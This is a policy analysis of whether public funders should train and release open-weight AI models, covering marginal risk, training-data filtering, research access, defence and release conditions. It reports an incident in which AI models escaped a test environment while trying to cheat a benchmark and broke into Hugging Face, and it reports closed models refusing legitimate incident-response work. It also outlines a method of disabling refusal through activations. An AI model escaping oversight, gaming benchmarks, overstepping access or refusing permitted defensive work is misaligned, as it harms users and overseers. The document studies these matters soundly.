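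The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for such flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Defenders still get the best models first, but the Firefox test casts doubt on the second assumption, because an attacker can now turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the fix.

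### Two releases under the same rule

Releasing a publicly funded model that is well behind existing open-weight models, such as Prelude 9B, adds almost nothing to the expected harm from hacking, so its marginal risk is close to zero. This is true even though the release is permanent and anyone can retrain the model for any purpose, because a criminal who wants help with hacking can already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and would gain nothing from Prelude.

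There are exceptions, because a model that is weak overall can still be the best at one thing. A small model that wrote unusually fluent Latvian might help scammers in Latvia. A more serious case would be Genesis-Science-1, which Arcee is training on the records of American national laboratories. It might trail other open models in general ability but lead them in some dangerous area of science. So a funder has to compare models on each threat as well as on general ability.

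In September 2026, by contrast, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. Before its release, a criminal who wanted that level of help had to use a closed service, which might refuse or report the request, or make do with a weaker open model. Afterwards, the same help was available with no effective controls. The release matters because it permanently removed protections that were still doing some good.

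The rule gives different answers for the two models because it compares each with its best existing substitute. Prelude's substitute is far better than Prelude, while every substitute for GLM-5.3 was either weaker or under somebody's control.

Marginal risk also depends on how long the strongest model would have stayed without an equal. If another developer was going to release a similar model anyway, the first release only brings the harm forward:

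marginal risk ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equal open-weight model would have appeared

Suppose, for illustration, that a released model causes $10 million of extra harm a month. The release adds $30 million of harm if a rival would have released an equally capable model three months later, and $120 million if nobody would have done so for a year.

Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals have an equally good model without safeguards. Three estimates put this period at about half a year. In October 2026, Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The Decoder's *AI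 offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the company Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months from 291 tasks.

The best closed models have since improved a lot. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. UK AISI cautions that past lags do not predict whether open developers can reproduce the largest recent gains.

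EUROPA's model is also due in 2027. If it outperformed the state of the art in hacking, its release would carry a marginal risk similar to or greater than that of GLM-5.3. The estimated grant makes this unlikely, and a model on the scale of the best open-weight models from early 2026 would add little risk by the time it appeared. Outperforming existing open models can make a public model both more useful and more dangerous, but not necessarily through the same capabilities. For example, the best model in Maltese would be very useful to Maltese speakers without helping hackers much.

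One weakness of the rule is that small increases in risk add up. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5% over the one before, each developer can reasonably call its own contribution minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Two companies about to release equally strong models can also each point to the other and claim a marginal risk of zero. One remedy is to measure every release against a baseline from a fixed date as well as against the latest competitor. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, since they accept baselines other than the current situation. They also say that their framework is not a complete guide to release, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

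### Removing dangerous material from training data

Most safeguards hide an ability that the model still has. Developers can instead remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user who downloads the weights would then have to teach the model the subject from scratch, because there is no hidden ability to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 16,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so an ordinary European grant could cover two or three. The filter first searched documents for a list of technical terms and kept those with fewer than two, which made up over 90% of the total. The strictest version removed all the rest, while another used a small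 language model to restore those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Their protection also lasted through further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled the other safeguards. That matters for public models, because a hospital or university that adapts one for its own use could otherwise remove the protection by accident.

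The method has a large gap, because the filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of chosen subjects, largely prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the right passage may not need the model's help. This is reasonable for single facts, but less so when a strong model can read fifty papers and combine their findings.

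It is also uncertain how far the results extend to frontier models. Kimi K2.5 used about 250 times as much training compute as each of these models, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. The researchers' longest attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so an attacker with more time and data could go further. The questions tested harmless knowledge related to weapons, which is a sensible precaution but measures danger only indirectly.

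Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the effect is larger than it looks from the drop in score. Even so, Ament and colleagues thought, based on early results, that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the ones on Firefox.

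Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Attacking software takes general skill at reading, writing and debugging code, which Moonshot was trying to improve. It could delete descriptions of attacks, but removing programming material would ruin the product. Facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from the other knowledge a useful model needs.

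Moonshot also filtered its data late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the filtering could affect only what the model learned in that later stage. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its original training data was still in the weights, and anyone could already download Kimi K3 itself. The public teams behind Apertus and Prelude trained their models from scratch, so they could have filtered the data before training began. A team that spends its grant on adapting Qwen or Kimi can't filter the data those models were originally trained on.

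## What releasing weights offers to safety research, defence and the spread of power

Supporters of release also cite safety. Outsiders can study an open-weight model, defenders can run it on their own machines, and no company or government can keep it to itself. A funder has to weigh these benefits against the marginal risk of a release. The benefits are a reason to spend public compute on a frontier model only if a model some months behind would not provide them just as well.

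### Research that needs the weights

Researchers can study a closed model by asking it questions, but some experiments need more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, an outsider can only send text and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a text), and allows fine-tuning.

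The probabilities help testers find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the replies would probably need thousands of attempts to see it, while one who has the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

Activations help to explain why a model behaves as it does. For example, researchers can record a model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, remove the average difference from the model's calculations, and see whether it stops refusing. If it does, they have found part of the mechanism behind refusal. They have also found a way to switch off a safeguard, so this kind of research can help attackers too.

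| Research task | What it needs | Can a controlled service support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model's answers | black-box access | yes |
| Estimating the chance of a rare answer | word probabilities | yes, if the provider returns them |
| Finding the internal cause of a behaviour | reading and changing activations | yes, through a special interface |
| Finding the worst an attacker could make the model do | unrestricted fine-tuning | partly, because the provider sets limits |
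| Repeating an audit years later | exactly the same model | only while the provider keeps it running |
| Measuring the effect of the training data | data, code and compute for retraining | no |

Open weights have been most useful for fine-tuning experiments. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant details change, on models that had been deliberately given flaws. It found that the training can entrench a flaw instead of removing it, based on 602 runs on seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A company that sold limited fine-tuning might well have refused to let customers train flawed models on purpose.

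Public compute has also supported this kind of work directly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) concerns midtraining, a stage between initial training on bulk text and post-training. The team thanked UK AISI for time on Isambard-AI and said the work would not have been possible without it. Part of the project also used closed services, with credits from OpenAI and Anthropic going towards generating training examples and grading answers.

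### Whether a controlled service would be enough

A company could give researchers much of this access without releasing the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools while the developer keeps the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, isolated environments where auditors can examine sensitive material. If arrangements like these worked well, a company could support most outside research and still withdraw a dangerous model.

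Few outsiders have such access. Most third-party evaluations are black-box, and the evaluators often have days rather than weeks. UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Secure enclaves, which protect a model while someone else works with it, are awkward to use because they still require all parties to be online at the same time. Even with a good service, researchers need the provider's permission and cannot repeat an experiment once the provider has withdrawn the model.

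But if a public consortium released a frontier model, nobody could use its weights to check what Anthropic or OpenAI had claimed about their own models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to scrutinise or challenge claims about frontier systems. To check claims about closed systems, these groups would need access to the systems as well as compute.

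Research on open models can help closed developers if the methods carry over. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques that others first developed on open-weight models. This is a good reply to the complaint that outside researchers study the wrong models, but a result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for a model that can work alone for a day.

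Researchers could test many of their results on stronger models that already exist. By June 2026, the consistency training team could have downloaded models far more capable than the ones it used, but it was limited by compute. It ran each experiment five times on the smaller models, with different random starting points, but only once on the 70-billion-parameter models. Since the results varied widely from run to run, the evidence for the larger models is much weaker.

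The cost of fine-tuning grows quickly with model size because larger models need more memory. Standard full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs two H100s and Kimi K3 needs about 560. Renting 560 H100s at the October 2026 transaction price would cost about $260,000 a week, if a provider would rent them for so short a time. Cheaper methods train a small set of added weights instead, but they cannot replace full fine-tuning in every experiment.

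For this research, then, public money would probably achieve more by paying for computing time on existing open-weight models than by funding a new one at the frontier. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommended that public compute go first to work that companies were likely to neglect, including interpretability and safety. It found that academics were already turning to models that companies had published. The number of papers studying Google's BERT at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

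### What fully open models add

Researchers can search a fully open model's training text for passages similar to its answers, but finding a similar passage does not prove that it caused the answer. To test that, they have to retrain the model on different data.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the non-profit Geodesic Research did this for text about AI itself. To test whether training on text about untrustworthy AIs makes a model less trustworthy, the group varied how the AIs in the text behaved, and found that this influenced the model's own tendencies. It did not know whether the effect would last through extensive post-training, or whether the method could prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour.

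The study ran on Isambard-AI and relied on software and data from open projects, including Ai2 and EleutherAI. Geodesic therefore did not have to write its own system for training across many chips or collect a whole dataset from the web. A company that published only its weights would not have provided that software or data.

This is a better case for publicly funded training than the general research case, because companies have good commercial reasons to keep their data private. It still does not require a frontier model. A fully open model six months behind the best closed one would be far stronger than Apertus or Olmo 3, and would let researchers trace abilities that those models lack. For tests that need only small models, EUROPA's estimated grant would cover about 500 runs of the size O'Brien and colleagues used to study data filtering.

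### Running a model during an attack

In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The models had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

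Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after a security incident. Fortune (2026) reports that it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

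Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, but its account is convincing that keeping weights private did not prevent the attack and hindered the response. The company added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised others to choose and test a model of their own before an emergency.

A closed provider could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. It could also install its model on a customer's machines, which would keep the logs private. A large bank might be able to arrange this, but a small organisation in the middle of an attack probably could not.

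GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job without being at the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one from four months earlier. Defenders who want to run a model privately already have several to choose from.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The July 2026 open letter on open weights argues that wider access lets more teams find and fix security flaws. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it and users install the fix, while an attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it immediately.

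The largest public record of AI-found flaws shows how far fixing can fall behind discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376. Anthropic calls this human checking the rate-limiting step.

The 12% figure somewhat overstates the delay, because some reports were recent and others may have been wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to the projects without an independent check. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger five months into the project and found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Those false leads also took up time that volunteers could have spent on real flaws.

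Large software companies have done much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in publicising these results, but they suggest that fixing can keep up with discovery where a company has paid engineers. These gains came from a closed model that Anthropic shared with selected partners, so they did not require releasing weights.

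Weaker open models can also help defenders. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models, six of them open-weight, the section of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw. However, selecting the right section had removed much of the difficulty, and Fort's company sells systems that make this selection. When he then gave six models the corrected code three times each, only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone.

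More powerful open-weight models would therefore help both attackers and defenders find flaws, without adding many people to fix them. They might also remove the head start that defenders now get from closed models. If a public programme eliminated the lag between open and closed models, criminals and defenders would get the same abilities at the same time. The defence argument supports having good open-weight models available, but it gives a funder little reason to push them to the frontier.

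The argument that open weights help defenders is also much weaker outside computer security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a company statement that AI might let attackers quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a worry rather than a measured result, but a hospital with a private copy of the same model would still have to wait for somebody to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

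### The open letter and its main opponent

The open letter focuses more on who controls AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published it on 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. According to 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, it began with 25 signatories. The list later grew to about 270.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with few providers. If many organisations can run and adapt strong models, no provider can cut them all off. Its signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They want protections against "real and demonstrated harms" but oppose premature restrictions.

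Many of them would profit from this policy because they sell chips or cloud computing. 吕 reports that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight AI over five years. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest shareholder, so it can gain with or without the policy. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model.

These interests are a reason to check the argument, but they do not make it wrong. People with less commercial interest have made similar points. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse,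 and that withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

Amodei's statement, published three days after the letter, is the best-argued reply. He says Anthropic has never asked for a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that they increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release.

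Anthropic has a lot to lose from cheap substitutes. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation, and these limits would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But his testing rule would also bind Anthropic, and it would exempt weaker models made by start-ups and universities.

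The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested, and mainly about who has to produce evidence first. Under the letter's approach, a government would need evidence of harm before restricting a model, whereas Amodei would make the developer test the model before releasing it. Because nobody can recall released weights, Amodei has the better argument for models near a dangerous level. He says much less about the danger that a few companies, including his own, will control the technology.

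### Who can afford to run a large model

A free model gives little power to people who cannot run it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 chips just to hold them. At eight chips per server, a user would need three servers, or 24 chips. Renting them at the October 2026 transaction price would cost about $66 an hour, or $576,000 a year, which a government ministry could afford but most schools and charities could not.

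*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that influence stays with a small group when few people have enough compute, even if the models are open. Usage data seem to support this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open models cost a sixth as much to deploy.

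Users without their own chips can run an open-weight model through a hosting company, and if they dislike its prices or rules, they can switch to another company without changing models. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. The second figure is an estimate because UK AISI did not use Z.ai's own service, but it suggests that users can get the ability of a closed model from seven months earlier for roughly half the price.

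Open models can also restrain closed companies' prices without taking most of their customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes evidence from one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and capabilities. If customers will switch, a closed company has to consider the open alternative when it sets prices. But companies that host open models depend on a few chip makers and large data centres, so open weights spread control over models more than control over hardware.

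### Rivals and faster competition

Anyone can download a released model, including a hostile government. Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian states, above all China, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks it makes no difference whether those states release the weights of their own models, since they might train the most dangerous one in secret. But if a Western programme released a frontier model, those states could use it as a free starting point.

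By contrast, an article in Just Security argues that export controls may delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and worldwide networks of developers have already spread the ability to innovate. This argument is more persuasive for models that others can soon match than for one with a clear lead. Chinese developers would gain little from a European model weaker than their own, but they could gain a great deal from one that beat every closed system.

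Release might also make it harder to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that they worried about competitive pressure as AI automates more AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. A handful of companies could agree to pause, but they could not bind everyone who had downloaded a frontier model and had the chips to develop it further.

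So far, open developers have mostly followed the closed ones, which weakens the claim that they are driving the race. They may still speed it up. If a free substitute arrives within months, a closed company has less time to recover its costs and more reason to release its next model quickly. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because closed companies also compete fiercely with one another.

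The case for needing a frontier model is stronger for spreading power than for research or defence. An open model six months behind the frontier limits what companies can charge for six-month-old abilities, but it does little to reduce the power that comes from having the best model. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could also become much harder to close. A programme would then have to reach the frontier to make a difference, and EUROPA's estimated grant is far too small for that.

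A programme of that size could do more to spread power by helping people use existing models. The open letter's signatories asked for compute for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets, tools and evaluations, but did not ask the government to train a frontier model. At 24 chips per copy, the roughly 8 million GPU-hours in EUROPA's grant would run 38 copies of Kimi K3 for a year.

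## What safety conditions a public funder can attach to compute

A public funder knows who wants to train a model, on which machine and at what scale, months before any weights exist. Regulators often find out much later. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A funder can also halt a project by closing its account on the machine. It loses that power once the developer publishes the weights, so its conditions have to take effect before then.

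The funder's leverage depends on whether the recipient has other compute. A university with no other source of chips will accept almost any reasonable condition, but a company like Domyn, which has its own cluster under construction, could finish the work elsewhere.

### The 2022 proposals

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, made the fullest early proposals while the United States was still planning its National AI Research Resource. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) argued that the resource should offer structured access to trained models as well as computing time.

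They argued partly from cost, estimating that training PaLM cost $9 million to $17 million, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of compute. For the price of training one model the size of Gopher, a funder could give each of America's roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI five times that study's budget.

The rest of the case was about safety. They expected companies to stop letting people download their best models, because released models are harder to sell and to protect from misuse. Academics would also worry about misuse of models they trained with public money. The resource could solve both problems by hosting models itself and letting researchers spend their grants to use them. Researchers would get access to most models easily, but would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse.

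Their forecast was only half right. The leading companies kept their best models closed, but other developers have released models that are a few months behind the best ones, and researchers now lack the chips to run and fine-tune these released models. The cost argument for public hosting has therefore held up better than the safety argument.

Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, also proposed that larger grants of compute require more review. They chose compute as the measure because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, which has more uses, good and bad. The applicant's stated purpose is a poor substitute, since somebody could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxins.

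| Size of grant | Suggested requirements |
|---|---|
| Small | a description of the project, a signed code of conduct, occasional spot checks |
| Large | a recognised risk-management framework, extended review, an agreed policy on publication, outside audits or simulated attacks, and a controlled service for the most capable models |

They suggested setting the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest final training runs, with different thresholds for fields such as protein folding, where the best models need much less. At 1% of the speculative figure for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Apertus and EUROPA's estimated grant would be above it, and Motif 3, TildeOpen and Prelude 9B would be below it.

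This scheme handles fine-tuning poorly. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 for a week on 560 H100s would use about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, under 3% of that threshold, yet the result could be far more dangerous than Apertus. Counting the original model's compute as well would subject even a team adapting Kimi K3 to read old parish registers to the heaviest review. A funder would do better to ask every applicant which model they are starting from and what they will train it on, and to review more closely the few projects that involve both a strong model and a dangerous subject.

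In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung made much the same recommendations to the British government in *Future of Compute Review*. They also asked whether academics might do better with money than with compute. A government can negotiate lower prices than a single university, but researchers may know better whether they need chips, staff or data.

Neither country appears to have adopted tiers of safety review. The American pilot did adopt part of the first proposal when it began in 2024, since OpenAI and Anthropic contributed access to their hosted models. Britain's review led to new machines. Duties that increase with compute have had more success in legislation, above all in the AI Act.

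### What programmes ask for now

Peer reviewers decide who gets time on EuroHPC's machines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) covers large language models and lists three criteria: excellence; innovation and impact; and quality of implementation. It describes its focus as "ethical" AI, but safety is not a separate criterion. Successful applicants get access within a month of the cut-off date and keep it for six months.

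UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, expects the people it supports to follow its research security rules, which mainly concern foreign partners, theft and exports rather than what a finished model can do. The government has also promised its AI Security Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. This is an advantage because the country's best testers can work on the same machines as the teams they might test.

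South Korea examines its recipients most closely, but mostly for purposes other than safety. The science ministry checked whether teams had built their models from scratch, and its published scores for the second round include no separate safety score. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds safety duties only for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times what Motif used.

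### Conditions before and during training

Vetting applicants can keep compute away from a front company or a team with poor security. The EU required EUROPA's leader to be under EU control, and the American pilot is for researchers and teachers at American institutions. Vetting takes some staff time and perhaps a few weeks. But it covers only the people who train the model, and anyone can use an open-weight model afterwards, including applicants the funder rejected.

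A funder can also ask the team to filter its training data. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make many of the decisions that affect safety before they release weights, during data selection and the first stage of training. Filtering suits publicly funded models trained from scratch, and it suits biology in particular, where O'Brien and colleagues found it much harder to undo than other safeguards.

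Filtering is also cheap. The compute it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. At the rate in their experiment, filtering 30 trillion tokens would take at most about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is around 8,700 H100-hours, or $24,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. Paying biologists to decide what to remove would probably cost more. The developers of Apertus filtered their data to respect website owners' wishes, but no large public programme appears to require filtering for dangerous subjects.

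Testing saved copies of the model during training gives early warning of dangerous abilities. A team could test after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the run, then again after post-training. The first three copies need a little post-training before they are tested, because a raw base model may fail a hacking test simply by not following the instructions. Designing good tests is expensive, but the computing cost of running them is small. At UK AISI's estimated $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2, having each of the four copies attempt a simulated network attack ten times would cost $1,840.

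These tests are most useful to the funder if it provides compute in instalments and makes each one depend on the previous test results. South Korea already evaluates performance about every six months before it provides more chips, and it could easily add a safety test. EuroHPC's six-month grants provide a similar opportunity for testing when projects need to renew.

### Conditions on release

Outside evaluation can catch dangers that a team has overlooked or would rather not find. The evaluators need time to fine-tune the model as well as question it, because criminals will be able to do the same. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only days before the planned release of its weights, which leaves little time to act on a bad result. A month would be safer. The frontier advances by about 1.2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the delay would make the model slightly less competitive,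 but this is a small loss given that nobody can reverse the release. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, arranged its test without a public grant, and a funder could make such testing compulsory.

With staged release, the developer gives the model to a limited group first, or publishes weaker versions before stronger ones. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. Heim and Anderljung propose starting with a few dozen researchers and paying them to find flaws. Staged release is most useful in computer security, where defenders can use the new model to find and fix holes within a few weeks, and much less useful against biological weapons. Each additional person given the weights could also leak them. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but public programmes do not seem to have made staging a condition.

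The strictest condition is to require that the model be hosted instead of released, which keeps safeguards and monitoring in place and allows the model to be withdrawn. But nobody else could then run the model privately, which takes away much of what the public was paying for, and someone has to pay for the service indefinitely. The Public AI Inference Utility hosts Apertus for people without their own chips, but the model's weights are also published.

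### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who study a model's internal calculations have the strongest objection to hosting, because ordinary services show them only text. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, gives them much more. The National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a short program that names a model, the internal values to record and any changes to make to them.
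2. NDIF's software, NNsight, turns the program into a set of instructions and sends them to a cluster where the model is already loaded.
3. The cluster runs the model with those changes and returns only the values the researcher asked for.

Many people can share one copy of a hosted model. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, more than a server with eight H100s has, but the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has let researchers experiment on it from a laptop. This kind of shared access is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

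NDIF serves models that anyone can already download, so it addresses the shortage of chips but not misuse. Using the same design for a secret model would be harder, because users could calculate the weights from the internal values. Many of a model's layers multiply a list of input numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 16,384 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 405B, then 16,384 sufficiently different inputs and their exact outputs are enough to calculate the whole table. Each token supplies one input and its output, so in principle a text of about 12,000 words could be enough. The host of a secret model would have to limit how many internal values leave the cluster, or return only summaries, which would make some experiments impossible.

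### The AI Act above and below 10²⁵ FLOP

EU law already imposes some of these conditions on the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

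A developer that publishes a smaller model's weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines do not extend this exemption to licences that forbid commercial use, so a winner of the 2024 Grand Challenge that chose such a licence would not have qualified.

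These exemptions don't apply to a model that poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are open. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order changes, as 高 explains. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement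 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect existing copies, so the office needs to evaluate the model before release.

A funder cannot rely on this law alone. EUROPA's estimated grant is slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but failed experiments do not count towards the threshold, so the finished model could easily fall below it. The EU would then have paid for a large open model that its developer has no automatic duty to test. The law also does not cover most fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model just over the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 24 times the compute for the week of fine-tuning on Kimi K3.

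### Open models under the American framework

In the United States, by contrast, a June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability, according to MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The process would determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and developers can volunteer such models for government review before release.

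Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on accounts from people briefed at the White House on 4 August, reported that the White House framework covers only closed-source frontier models and explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release. The review of a covered model lasts 30 days, during which the developer limits its own employees' access, stores the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

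This may not last. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. Two months later, the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as one of the unanswered questions.

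The exemption could help or harm open-weight developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that some expect it to help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary arrangement with American companies was never likely to cover them.

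Because of the exemption, American agencies have to write their own conditions for publicly funded models. If the Energy Department gave a company half of Solstice to train an open model, the framework as reported in August would not prompt anyone to test the model. The department could still require in its contract that CAISI test it.
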